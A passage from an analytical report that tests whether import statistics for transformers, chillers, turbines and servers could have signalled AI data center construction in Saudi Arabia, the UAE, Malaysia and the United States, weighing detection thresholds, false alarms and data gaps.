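| Al-Saad, Riyadh (Humain) | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender | Not given |
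| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | Commitment | Not given |
| Humain campus | 6 GW | Contractor advising on early plans | Not given |

The only new Humain capacity due by the end of 2026 was 14 MW of Nvidia systems, about 6,000 chips. Another 70 MW of Nvidia systems is planned from mid-2027, and the first capacity at Oxagon is planned from the last quarter of that year. Saudi Arabia therefore has no large known build to test trade signals against yet.

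None of these reports names a supplier of transformers or chillers. The sites will probably draw on the grid. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to 1.4 billion riyals (about $373 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections to serve up to 1 GW of computing, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The calculated $62 million of transformers would be a sixth of the full loan, which seems plausible because the loan also covers power lines, switchgear and construction. Humain signed the loan so recently that the equipment would probably reach customs in 2027 or later.

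The 100 MW under way at Oxagon needs about $6 million of large transformers. A rise in Saudi imports has to reach about $197 million to stand out. Even if Humain reached its full 3 GW target and every transformer arrived in the same year, imports would rise by only $186 million.

### One grid contract outweighs the data centers

Saudi Arabia is buying far more transformers for its electricity grid than its data centers need. In August 2025 the Chinese manufacturer TBEA announced that it was one of the winning bidders to supply the Saudi Electricity Company with power transformers and reactors (coils that keep the voltage steady on long lines). Solarbe's *中标沙特164亿元订单 特变电工国际业务加速前进* (2025), which reprints TBEA's release, puts the expected total at 16.4 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion), of which the Saudi company must buy at least 70%.

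FilingReader's *TBEA secures major Saudi contract, reports strong H1 2025 performance* (2025), an automated summary, gives the contract's value as 16.4 billion riyals, which would be about $4.4 billion. The currency is probably wrong, because TBEA's own release and the Bloomberg report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 both use yuan. FilingReader adds that the agreement runs for seven years.

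The order covers 570 transformers and 108 reactors, at an average of about $3.4 million each. This is close to the $3 million assumed earlier for a 100 MVA transformer. Reactors fall under a different code, so an analyst should exclude them. If reactors and transformers cost about the same and deliveries were spread evenly over seven years, the transformers would add roughly $195 million to $280 million a year to Saudi imports, depending on how much of the order the Saudi company takes. Data centers with 3 to 4.5 GW of computing would need the same amount.

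One supplier's share of one tender would therefore bring Saudi imports to or above the detection threshold. It would also exceed the $152 million of large transformers that Saudi Arabia imported from all countries in 2022. The effect may be temporary, because TBEA will supply the order from China only until it has built a factory in Saudi Arabia. Once that factory opens, imports should fall, even if the country keeps installing transformers at the same rate. A baseline fitted to the years of heavy imports would then be too high, and imports of transformers for a new data center could go undetected.

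TBEA's contract is part of a much larger programme. The Saudi Electricity Company said in 2024 that it would invest 472 billion riyals, or about $126 billion, over six years. EnterpriseAM's *Alfanar, SEC ink SAR 20 bn contracts for power infrastructure projects* reports that the company has also signed 46 agreements worth 54.2 billion riyals, and that one of its projects is a 7 GW direct-current line between the country's central, western and southern regions. Some of this new grid may eventually supply data centers, but most of the demand would exist without them.

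### A flag in Saudi Arabia would have been a false alarm

Saudi imports under the wider heading, 8504, were already rising before Humain broke ground at Oxagon. In 2022, imports under that heading from South Korea, China and the UAE rose by a combined $214 million, according to OEC. Imports of large transformers (8504.23) were $152 million, still below their 2019 level, so an analyst tracking only that code would have seen nothing unusual.

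The figures for 2024 suggest another rise. Trading Economics lists imports of $104 million from Turkey, $84 million from Sweden, $71 million from Italy and $53 million from Germany. In 2022 Germany supplied $41 million. Turkey, Sweden and Italy weren't among the top five suppliers that year, so each must have supplied less than the $40 million that came from the United States, which ranked fifth. Imports from these four European suppliers therefore rose by at least $150 million in two years. The exact amount is uncertain because the two websites may process the customs data differently. Imports from China or South Korea may also have fallen, which would offset some or all of the rise.

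If the rule had flagged Saudi Arabia on the 2024 data, published some time in 2025, Humain's first 14 MW could have been recorded as a hit because it was due in the last quarter of 2026, within the 24-month window. But 14 MW of computing needs less than $1 million of large transformers, too little to have caused the rise. To prevent such coincidences from counting as hits, the analyst should require the excess to be roughly the size that the known build would produce.

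Broader Saudi statistics are more recent but hardly useful. GASTAT, the Saudi statistics authority, reported that imports of machinery and electrical equipment rose 28.5% in 2024. In the second quarter of 2025 they rose 29%, or 15.2 billion riyals (about $4 billion), according to Argaam's *Saudi merchandise imports rise 13% to SAR 235.7B in Q2 2025* (2025), and in October 2025 they were 26.3% higher than a year earlier, according to GASTAT. The second-quarter increase alone was about 65 times the cost of the transformers for a 1 GW data center. The category covers everything from pumps to phones, including servers, so some of the growth may be AI hardware.

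Solar power also raises converter imports. The Chinese company Sineng won a contract to supply 2.6 GW of inverters to two Saudi solar plants, according to North American Clean Energy's *2.6GW! Sineng Electric Secures PV Inverter Supply Contract in Saudi Arabia*.

### Should an announced site count as a known build?

The result for Saudi Arabia depends heavily on how the analyst treats sites that are planned but not built. If Humain's 6 GW campus counts as a known build, the rule will miss it, because nobody has imported equipment for it. That miss would show only that a site without equipment does not appear in trade data. If the campus counts as the absence of a build, an early delivery of transformers for it would look like a false alarm, even though the rule had correctly detected equipment for a data center.

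It is probably best to leave such sites out of the score until construction starts. Epoch AI applies a similar rule to its database. The analyst would treat Saudi Arabia as a placebo country up to 2024, leave 2025 and 2026 unscored, and score Oxagon after it opens. The years up to 2024 would then help to estimate the false-alarm rate, where the test most needs data.

The UAE also has a gap between announcements and likely construction. Wood Mackenzie, as cited by Chambers, expects the country's data centers to use just over 6 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from about 3 TWh in 2025. The 1 GW Stargate UAE campus would use 8.8 TWh a year running constantly, or 5.3 to 7 TWh at the 60 to 80% average load that Epoch AI considers typical. The forecast therefore seems to imply that much less than the full 1 GW will be running by 2030. An analyst who expected transformers for the whole campus by then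 would probably count a miss against the rule unfairly.

### War in the Gulf

Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain shortly after war broke out in the Gulf in 2026, according to El Colombiano. The UAE has since changed its plans and is replacing the single campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

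Splitting a program across many sites makes them harder to find in satellite images, but it barely affects national import totals, which add up the equipment for every site. The exception is very small sites, whose transformers can fall below the 10,000 kVA floor. If a site has three transformers and any two can carry the load, this happens below about 15 MW of computing. A 1 GW program split into 50 MW sites would stay above the floor, and might need more transformers in total because each site needs its own spare.

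War also weakens the test. In Ukraine, repairs and backup power produced a surge in equipment imports as large as a data center's. An analyst who excludes countries at war on their own territory probably has to exclude the UAE for 2026, when its largest AI data center was due to open. If the analyst keeps that year, a flag might come from war damage rather than a new data center.

It is unclear whether the fighting also delayed shipments of heavy equipment, and no published measure of such delays turned up. FRED's *Imports of Goods for Saudi Arabia*, a monthly International Monetary Fund series of total imports, ran to June 2026 as of its last update in mid-September, so it should show any sharp wartime fall. A normal total wouldn't rule out such delays, however, because a few late transformers would hardly affect it.

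### Verdicts

| Event the flag must precede | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Miss. Large transformers were normal in 2023 (measured), and imports under the wider heading from four main suppliers rose 3% in 2024 (measured) | Miss. Humain announced its sites before it needed equipment (calculated) |
| Visible construction | Miss. Work started in May 2025, and the 2025 import total appeared in 2026 at the earliest (calculated) | Miss at Oxagon. Work began more than a year before its planned opening, and its trace is about $6 million (calculated) |
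| Energization | Probable miss on transformers (calculated). Turbines can't be scored without Italian export records | Too early to score. The expected trace is about 3% of the threshold (calculated) |

The UAE's result before energization is the least certain of these. It lacks monthly data on exports to the UAE of large transformers from China and South Korea from early 2025, and of gas turbines from Italy from late 2025. If the transformer shipments rose by $50 million or more within a year, the verdict would change, and the estimate of the trace would probably be too low.

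## Malaysia

Malaysia should be the easiest of the four countries to test. Before the boom it imported only about $50 million of large transformers a year, so a site of roughly 290 MW could stand out. Its statistical office publishes trade figures every month, and it has a cluster of large data centers in Johor, the southern state that borders Singapore. But most of the test has to be calculated, because the only free import series found for code 8504.23 ends in 2019.

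### Dating the Johor boom

Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020 and about 80% of Malaysia's operating capacity in 2024, according to AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026). AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, partly attributes the growth to Singapore's ban on large new data centers from 2019 to 2022.

The table combines figures from AMRO, *Johor emerges as data centre hub powerhouse in Southeast Asia* (MIDA, Malaysia's investment agency) and *First phase of Johor's data centre strategic plan set for completion* (The Star, 2024). The mid-2025 counts come from *Data centres at the core of Johor's digital economy push* (Yip). The 2026 figures are Cushman & Wakefield's, as reported in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026).

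| Date | Running in Johor | Under construction | Planned or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Almost none | – | – |
| June 2024 | 9 sites, nearly 1,280 MW | 6 sites, 1,490 MW | About 30 sites |
| September 2024 | 10 sites | 7 sites | 36 applications |
| End of 2024 | 12 sites, 397 MW | 28 sites, 899 MW, including planned ones | – |
| Mid-2025 | 13 sites | 15 sites | 14 approved in principle |
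| Mid-2026 | 1,110 MW | 602 MW | 2,486 MW |

Yip's counts total 42, the same number of approved projects that Johor's chief minister gave for the second quarter of 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johor leads data centre investment, projects worth RM164bil approved for Q2* (2025). The table therefore lists them under that quarter.

The apparent fall in running capacity from 1,280 MW to 397 MW in six months probably comes from comparing two different measures. Yip quotes the property consultancy Knight Frank for an "aggregate supply" of 1,296 MW at the end of 2024. AMRO, which also uses Knight Frank's data, splits that total into 397 MW of existing supply and 899 MW of future supply. MIDA's 1,280 MW is therefore probably the capacity the nine sites will have when they are full. Electricity use supports the smaller figure, since Malaysian data centers drew 485 MW in March 2025, according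 to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*.

By March 2026 that load had reached 1,054 MW. Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, has committed about 4.5 GW to 36 operating data centers and 3.8 GW to another 23 under construction. The operating sites therefore use less than a quarter of the power committed to them.

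Estimates of the capacity under construction differ almost as much. The property firm JLL estimates 1,500 MW in Johor, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026). That is 2.5 times Cushman & Wakefield's figure.

Not all of these sites run AI. The two Malaysian sites that Epoch AI names belong to DayOne, a Singapore-based developer that has doubled its financing for Johor to 30 billion ringgit, or about $7.3 billion (Hsiao, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*, 2026). YTL Power has doubled its planned site at Kulai to 1.2 GW, according to Focus Malaysia. In January 2026, TM Nxera signed for 280 MW of power for an "AI-ready" campus (The Star, *TM Nxera partners with TNB to secure 280MW for data centre campus*, 2026). The Chinese firm ZDATA planned to open the first building of its AI data center at Gelang Patah by the end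 of March 2026 (Kamel, *ZDATA’s RM8 Billion Johor AI Data Centre*, 2026). A search found no confirmed energization date for any of these sites, so the test here scores Johor as a whole.

### When large transformers should have stood out

Imports under 8504.23 need to rise about $18 million above normal to stand out. At the price and redundancy assumed earlier, that buys 600 MVA of transformers, enough for about 380 MW at the grid connection. When Malaysia passed that threshold depends on whether builders size substations for the power sites use now or the power they will use when full.

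The growth rates in The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026) imply that data center load grew from 485 MW in March 2025 to about 850 MW in the fourth quarter. At that pace, load would have been 380 MW above its March level by around the turn of the year. If transformer imports follow current use and, as in the earlier worked example, reach port five months before energization, the 12-month import total would have crossed the threshold around August 2025.

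If builders instead install everything at the start, the nine sites that Johor counted as complete in June 2024 would have needed about 2,000 MVA, worth $61 million, over roughly three and a half years, an average of $17 million a year. Construction was speeding up, so the crossing would have come in 2023 or 2024. Developers who open a campus in stages probably fall between the two cases.

Either flag would have come after the boom was announced. By May 2024 the federal government had approved 144 billion ringgit of data center investment in two years, 90 billion of it in Johor, according to The Star's *Johor still attracting strong interest from data centre companies, says exco man* (2024). A flag in 2023 or 2024 would still have come before most of the capacity opened, because Johor's operating capacity nearly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. A flag in August 2025 would have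 come after at least the first 400 MW had opened.

Malaysia's other power projects could also have caused the flag. AMRO expects the country to add 6 to 8 GW of gas-fired capacity by 2030. At $30 per kVA and with no spares, the transformers for those power stations would cost $190 million to $250 million. The transformers for all 4.5 GW of planned data center supply would cost about $213 million. The government also approved 43 billion ringgit of capital spending by Tenaga Nasional for 2025 to 2027, according to Bernama. Data centers are one reason for building this capacity, so the two would be hard to separate even with a correct baseline.

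### What Malaysia publishes

Malaysia's tariff divides transformers more finely than the six-digit code does. Treayo's tariff database page *Electrical transformers, static converters (for example, rectifiers) and inductors* lists 72 national codes under heading 8504, including one within 8504.23 for units of up to 20,000 kVA. An analyst could exclude those units and look for the 100,000 kVA units that large campuses tend to buy. Customs records the number of units as well as their value, which would help to distinguish a rise in the number of transformers from a rise in their price. Importers have little reason to misdeclare, since the duty is 5% and falls to zero for qualifying goods under trade agreements with China, South Korea and Japan.

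Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin April 2025* (2025) reported April's headline totals on 20 May. A shipment therefore appears in Malaysia's totals 20 to 50 days after it clears customs, depending on when in the month it arrives. The worked example assumed a two-month delay, so its three months of warning before energization would become about four.

*Malaysia Imports*, from the commercial data vendor CEIC, lists monthly series going back to 2000, but it uses SITC, a United Nations classification that groups liquid-filled transformers of every size together. As of June 2026, the World Bank's free *Malaysia Trade* page ended at 2023. A search found no free series for Malaysian imports of chillers or generating sets from 2022 to 2026, so public data can't show when imports of either first crossed a threshold.

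Revisions to national totals look harmless. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the Department of Statistics Malaysia changed its figure for 2024 imports by only 0.04%. A labelling mistake caused a larger error. The department's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026) gives a 6.2% rise in 2025 imports in its text but a 3.6% fall in its table. The table's "January to December" row seems to omit December, because adding that month's 133.7 billion ringgit reproduces the rise in the text. Trading Economics repeated the table's corresponding fall in exports as news. A rule that read the table automatically would have recorded a fall in imports for a year in which they rose.

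### Equipment made in Malaysia

Import figures leave out anything a developer buys from a factory inside Malaysia, but such purchases seem to be the exception so far for power and cooling equipment. AMRO finds that foreign manufacturers supply almost every part of a Malaysian data center, including generators and backup power supplies, and that only about 30% of the value added from capital spending stays in the country, mostly in construction.

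This problem probably doesn't affect large transformers. Malaysia exported only $23,066 worth of them under code 8504.23 in 2019, according to *Malaysia*, far less than the price of one unit. Local factories may still have made some for the home market.

The smaller transformers beside the data halls are more exposed. SGB-MY, the Malaysian subsidiary of the German manufacturer SGB-SMIT, supplies cast-resin models, whose windings are insulated with solid resin instead of liquid. Its managing director says in w.media's *Spotlight on the quiet transformer in data centers* that a 100 MW data center needs 40 to 120 distribution transformers, typically 3 to 5 MVA each. Forty 5 MVA units total 200 MVA and 120 units of 3 MVA total 360 MVA, which at $30 per kVA would be worth $6 million to $11 million.

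Those imports would fall under the code for dry-type transformers above 500 kVA. Malaysia was the world's fourth-largest importer of these in 2019, at $58 million, according to *Malaysia*. Imports varied so little from 2015 to 2019 that a rise of about $16 million, equivalent to 150 to 275 MW of data centers, would stand out. On size alone, this would be a slightly better signal than large transformers, but every unit that SGB-MY or a competitor builds in Malaysia would weaken the signal.

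Local manufacturing may weaken the import signal most for chillers. Malaysia has a large air-conditioning industry, and foreign companies such as Japan's Daikin have factories there, but no published figure was found for how many locally made chillers go to data centers. Projects approved by the national Data Centre Task Force must have at least 30% local content, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). The state of Selangor applies its own 30% rule to areas that include cooling systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Equipment imports per megawatt may therefore fall over time without anyone trying to hide data centers.

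### The April 2025 spike

Malaysia's imports of capital goods (machines and equipment that businesses use to produce other things) rose 114.1% in April 2025 from a year earlier, to 23.6 billion ringgit. *Malaysia Imports Hit All-Time High* (Coloma, 2025) reported that total imports grew 20%, while economists had expected 3.3%. An analyst looking for data centers might have assumed the jump in capital goods was cooling and power equipment.

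The official bulletin shows that capital goods rose by about 12.6 billion ringgit (roughly $2.9 billion), while machinery, which should include chillers, generating sets and gas turbines, rose by only 1.6 billion. Even if the whole machinery increase went into capital goods, about 10 billion ringgit of the rise in capital goods came from something other than machinery or transport equipment.

Most of the rest was almost certainly electronics. Imports of electrical and electronic products rose by 21.5 billion ringgit, or 65%. About half of that probably left the country again, since Malaysia's re-exports rose by 10.6 billion. Most of what stayed was finished equipment rather than loose chips. Chips usually count as intermediate goods, and imports of those fell 1.7%.

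The countries of origin point to servers. Electronics imports from the United States more than quadrupled, and total imports from Taiwan, where many AI servers are made, doubled. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because a US rule limiting exports of AI chips to Malaysia and many other countries was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. (The US government dropped it days before.)

An analyst could therefore have told electronics from machinery on the day of release, but would have needed more detailed codes to separate servers from telecoms equipment. TradeInt, a trade-data vendor, has such codes, but only for the full year. Heading 8471, which covers computers including servers, made up 15.2% of Malaysia's $31.0 billion of imports from Taiwan in 2025 and 13.0% of its $28.6 billion from the United States, a total of about $8.4 billion.

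Transformers are electrical goods, so they probably fall in the same broad category as servers. The transformers for a 1 GW site would make up just over 1% of that category's April rise, too little to detect in the published totals.

The spike was also short. Capital goods imports had already risen 41.5% in December 2024, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Perangkaan Perdagangan Luar Negeri Malaysia*, but they fell 11.8% in December 2025. Data center load grew 24% from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the next quarter. As with Ukraine's transformer imports, a rule that compares single months would have stopped signaling while the growth behind the imports continued.

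### Ramli's comparison of chips and cooling equipment

*Pattern Recognition of Artificial Intelligence Hardware in Global Trade Data* (Ramli, 2026) is the closest published attempt at this kind of detection. Ramli, of the Asia School of Business in Kuala Lumpur, posted it on a personal web page. Ramli compares the value of each economy's imports of integrated circuits (HS 8542) with the weight of its imports under HS 8419, which Ramli treats as cooling equipment. Chips in use give off heat, so a country that imports many chips and little cooling equipment is probably storing the chips or re-exporting them.

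Mainland China imports both chips and about 123,000 tonnes of thermal equipment a year, so Ramli classifies it as a place that runs its chips. Southeast Asian countries import many chips but little thermal equipment, so Ramli calls them "Assembly and Integration Centers" that package chips for export rather than host the cooling equipment that large data centers need.

The first half of that description is right, since Malaysia does package chips on a huge scale. According to TradeInt, Malaysia imported about $24 billion of integrated circuits from Taiwan and the United States in 2025, nearly three times its imports of computers from the same two countries. But Johor contradicts the second half. Malaysia's data centers were drawing 485 MW in March 2025 and more than twice that a year later. Ramli's ratio can't show that a country does both, because the chips imported for packaging make even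 large imports of cooling equipment look small.

The codes are also a poor fit. HS 8419 covers machinery that treats materials by changing their temperature, such as dryers, sterilisers and heat exchangers. It includes some data center equipment, but chillers fall under 8418 and air conditioners under 8415. AI processors mostly reach a data center inside servers (8471) or on circuit boards (8473), so 8542 largely misses them. Comparing the value of 8471 with the weight of 8418.69 would be a better test, though Malaysia's own chiller factories could still make the country look short of cooling.

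Ramli doesn't check the classes against a list of known data centers, so the paper gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. It attributes one suspicious rise, in Eastern Europe's imports of thermal equipment, to manufacturers moving east, mainly because the equipment came from Central and Western Europe. But where a heat exchanger was made doesn't show what it cools. The paper is right to measure the equipment by weight, which price rises don't inflate.

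### Which rose first

The table shows the first month, among those with available figures, when each Malaysian series was more than 20% higher than a year earlier. For large transformers, it uses the $18 million threshold instead.

| Import series | First crossing | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronic products | April 2024 or earlier (+21.4%) | Measured |
| Capital goods | December 2024 or earlier (+41.5%) | Measured |
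| Machinery, equipment and parts | Not by April 2025 (+17.6%) | Measured |
| Heading 8504, transformers and converters | Not in October 2024 (+1.3%) | Measured |
| Large transformers (8504.23) | Between 2023 and August 2025 | Calculated |
| Chillers and generating sets | – | Not available from public data |

Among the measured series, electronics imports rose first and by far the most. Servers for Johor are a plausible explanation for the April 2024 rise, because Malaysia's exports of electronics grew only 0.6% that month. If chip packaging had caused the whole rise in imports, exports would normally have risen too, although factories may have been building up stock. The import figure appeared more than a year before the latest date calculated for large transformers.

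The transformer signal should come first, since a site needs its transformers before it can run its servers. The electronics signal appears first in the published data because it is much larger. Epoch AI's cost model implies about $26 billion of servers and networks per gigawatt, compared with $62 million of transformers, a ratio of more than 400 to 1.

The server figures also roughly match the growth in data center load. At $26 billion per gigawatt, $8.4 billion of computers would use about 320 MW. Between March 2025 and March 2026, data center load grew by 569 MW, or about 440 MW of IT load after subtracting cooling and losses. The two figures needn't agree closely, because some of the imported computers were laptops, ordinary servers cost less than AI servers, and other countries also supply Malaysia.

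Local assembly also makes the server signal less clear. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn and the American company Supermicro make integrated server racks in Malaysia, according to AMRO. A rack from either factory reaches Johor without its own customs entry, and its imported parts are indistinguishable in customs data from parts for racks that the factory will export.

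## The United States

Import figures can show that the United States is building AI data centers without showing where, because the country has so many of them. Epoch AI lists 14 large AI sites in Texas alone. In a small country, by contrast, detecting a boom is nearly the same as finding the data center behind it. The national boom appeared in US imports at about the time the first very large sites opened. Imports mostly could not be linked to individual sites, with the possible exception of some gas turbines from South Korea.

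### The national boom

The main evidence comes from *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026), the source of the list of 645 codes described earlier. Waugh asked a large language model to judge how closely the goods in each of 18,364 ten-digit import codes relate to building and running AI infrastructure. The model cross-referenced the customs description with information from the North American Industry Classification System, which US agencies use to group businesses by what they produce, and rated each code high, medium or low. Only codes rated high count as AI-related. Because the results could depend on the wording of the prompt, Waugh also tried other prompts and a coarser matching technique without a language model. The Minneapolis Fed reports that the results were similar.

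AI-related goods rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025. Their value grew 73% over those two years, while imports of everything else grew 3%. Imports of the two groups had moved together until the start of 2024. By January 2026, monthly imports of AI-related goods were 111% above their 2023 average, and imports of goods rated low were 14% below their 2023 average.

The Minneapolis Fed also gives a 2025 total of $379 billion, which doesn't fit the 23% share. Figures from the Coalition for a Prosperous America imply that the United States imported about $3.5 trillion of goods that year, and 23% of that is about $800 billion. The dollar total may cover a narrower set of goods. The growth rates agree, so the main finding seems to hold.

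Trade policy widened the gap somewhat. By the end of 2025, AI-related goods faced an effective tariff of 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other goods, because exemptions covered about 69% of AI-related goods. Tariffs may therefore explain some of the weak growth in other imports, but they can't explain why the gap opened a year before the 2025 tariffs. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) adds that Waugh doesn't separate price from volume, and that apartment buildings and office towers use the same cooling systems as data centers.

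None of the published summaries gives a growth rate for power and cooling equipment alone, but they allow a rough upper limit on growth in all AI-related imports other than computer hardware. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026), Waugh writes that computer hardware accounts for about half of AI-related trade and that imports of it have grown by triple digits since 2023. If all AI-related imports in 2023 equal 100, they were 173 in 2025, of which hardware was about 86. If hardware at least doubled, it was at most 43 in 2023. Everything else then grew from at least 57 to about 87, or by at most about 50%. This category also includes networking equipment and specialty materials, so growth in transformers and chillers could be higher or lower.

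### How early the boom was visible

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, switched on its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, in the summer of 2024. The first buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene began operating in 2025. AI-related imports pulled away from other imports before either site opened, but an analyst at the time would have had less warning than that, because a few months of faster growth aren't enough to raise a flag.

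S&P Global's *Tariff Trouble* (2025) reports 49.1% growth in a basket of data center goods for the second quarter of 2024, apparently compared with a year earlier. A rule with a 20% margin would have flagged that quarter when the June figures came out in early August 2024, about when Colossus 1 opened and roughly a year before Abilene did. However, S&P Global published its basket in 2025, so this result benefits from hindsight.

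Panjiva's report of surging shipments of cooling systems, transformers and servers is better evidence because it seems to date from the same summer. It mentions the tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles that Canada announced in late August 2024. The report is the closest thing to real-time detection in the American record, but Panjiva's analysts had set out to study data centers, so they already knew what to look for.

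### Most of the growth in transformers has other causes

US imports under heading 8504, which includes transformers and converters, rose 120%, from $16.1 billion in 2020 to $35.4 billion in 2025, according to the Coalition. Imports outside the Coalition's nine categories of data center equipment grew 37% over the same period.

Much of the 120% increase is inflation. *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that transformer prices rose about 80% in five years. If all prices under the heading had risen by 80%, import volume would have grown by only about 22%. The true figure is probably higher, because the heading also covers converters, whose prices may have risen less.

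Grid renewal accounts for much of the rest. US demand for substation transformers rose 116% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for the small distribution transformers that serve streets and buildings has risen 41% since 2019. The Department of Energy attributes the shortage partly to an aging grid and rising electricity use. Data centers contribute to the rising use, so the categories overlap.

By a rough calculation, the biggest AI sites explain only a small part of the growth in U.S. imports of large transformers. Epoch AI's 96 sites have 15.1 GW of IT load. If 12 GW of that is in the United States and its transformers arrived over three years, then at $49 million of imports per gigawatt, these sites account for about $200 million of imports a year. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the market for these transformers has grown nearly 300% since 2020. If imports kept pace, annual imports would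 have risen by about $2.7 billion, and the listed AI sites would account for about 7% of that increase. The true share for data centers is higher, since Epoch AI's list misses many AI sites and leaves out ordinary data centers, but it would have to be several times higher for data centers to be the main cause of the growth.

### Memphis

xAI put Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory, according to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put its power at about 300 MW and say that xAI built it in 122 days. A buyer who ordered a large transformer in 2024 could expect to wait more than two years, so xAI can't have ordered this equipment in the normal way after choosing the site. It must have used equipment that somebody already had or had already ordered.

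The grid wasn't ready either. Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty*, reported that the Memphis utility was still working to meet xAI's first requests for power when the company announced plans for a rapid expansion. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on site. Ontiveros and colleagues discuss Solaris Energy, a Texas company that rents out turbines, in connection with xAI's power supply. If Solaris imported its turbines, the customs entries would date from when it built up its fleet, not from the turbines' move to Memphis.

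A company affiliated with xAI bought land in Memphis for Colossus 2 in March 2025, paying almost $80 million. The land is next to an 802 MW gas-fired power plant, according to Lockwood. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site had 946 MW of IT power by August 2026. xAI placed its turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

Satellite images showed Colossus 2 far more clearly than customs records could. For June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimates the power available for computing there at about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and, separately, about 900 MW based on the turbines. Neither estimate required knowing where the equipment came from.

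The transformers for 946 MW would add about $46 million to imports at the working price, 29% of the $159 million needed to stand out in the US figures. A search found no published origin for the transformers or chillers at either Memphis site.

### The power plant from overseas

In July 2025 Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said that xAI was buying a power plant overseas and shipping it to the United States because it couldn't get a new one there in time. Musk confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms xAI is buying an overseas power plant*, and w.media's *Musk’s xAI buys overseas power plant to power one million AI GPUs* (2025) repeats the story. Neither report names the seller or the country, and a search found no later report that such a plant had arrived. Only the buyer has confirmed the purchase, and nobody can yet match it to a customs entry.

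The best-documented foreign purchase came three months later, in October 2025, when the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility agreed to supply two 380 MW gas turbines to a large US technology company by the end of 2026 (Cook 2025). Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Order for Three Gas Turbines* covers a second contract with the same customer, signed in December, for one turbine in 2027 and two in 2028. Doosan did not name the buyer, but on 5 January 2026 Musk replied "True" after SemiAnalysis posted that xAI had bought five of these turbines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Musk Personally Confirms*.

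The July story may have been an early and slightly garbled account of the Doosan deal, or it may describe something else. The timing fits either explanation. Patel spoke of a power plant, which suggests existing equipment, while Doosan is selling new turbines.

Doosan has since announced an order for seven more 380 MW turbines with generators for a US data center, one a month from May 2029, bringing the total to 12 (Cook, 2026, *Doosan Enerbility Secures Another Large-Scale Turbine Order with U.S. Client*). It has also announced an order for a 370 MW steam turbine and generator for an AI data center. Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Rises 3% on First U.S. Steam Turbine Order* says only that the steam turbine's buyer is presumed to be xAI.

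At $400 to $600 per kW, one 380 MW turbine costs $152 million to $228 million. The first two would add $304 million to $456 million to imports, or 7 to 10 times the value of the imported transformers for all of Colossus 2. They would be hard to notice in total US turbine imports, which are rising quickly for other reasons, but they should be obvious in imports from South Korea, because Doosan had never exported a gas turbine before and the normal level of these imports is probably close to zero.

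An analyst would learn little from that entry that wasn't already public. Turbines that land in December 2026 would appear in US import figures in early February 2027, about 16 months after Doosan announced the contract and 13 months after Musk confirmed the buyer. Colossus 2 was already running by then.

The turbines might still give warning of an expansion. The Korea Times' *Doosan chair heads to US as Elon Musk confirms xAI's gas turbine* quotes SemiAnalysis as saying they will power an additional cluster equivalent to more than 600,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Turbines of this size take months to install, so the import figure should be published before they start running.

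### Abilene

Much less public information is available about the Stargate campus in Abilene. Epoch AI puts its IT load at 824 MW. At the working price, its transformers would add about $40 million to imports over the whole construction period. But the refurbished transformers that Crusoe, the builder, used as a stopgap would add nothing to imports. Crusoe probably bought new ones too, and some of those may have been imported. A search found no published origin for the new transformers, or for the campus's turbines and chillers.

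Abilene is a site of more than 800 MW, but it has no documented purchase that a customs analyst could have found. The campus may have left a trace in the trade data, but counting it as detected would require the builder's purchase records, because any rise in national transformer imports could have come from hundreds of other buyers.

### Tariff lines, ports and ship manifests

US trade data are much more detailed than the national totals used so far. The Census Bureau publishes imports by ten-digit code and country of origin about five weeks after the end of each month. It also publishes ten-digit figures for each customs district (a group of nearby ports) and six-digit figures for each port.

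Extra digits in a trade code help only if importers and customs officers use them as an analyst expects. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) found that imports under the ten-digit code for graphics processors are far below what Nvidia's chip production would suggest. The chips probably arrive inside servers and graphics cards, which have other codes. The United States and Taiwan also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 both recorded about $13 billion of trade in three server-related codes combined, but they disagreed about which code accounted for most of the trade. An analyst who used Taiwan's records as mirror data for a single code would have found a large gap that reflected only this difference in classification.

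The Doosan turbines have a similar problem. They could appear under 8411.82 or, if a turbine and its generator arrive as one unit, under 8502.39. A complete power plant shipped in pieces could be spread over several more codes.

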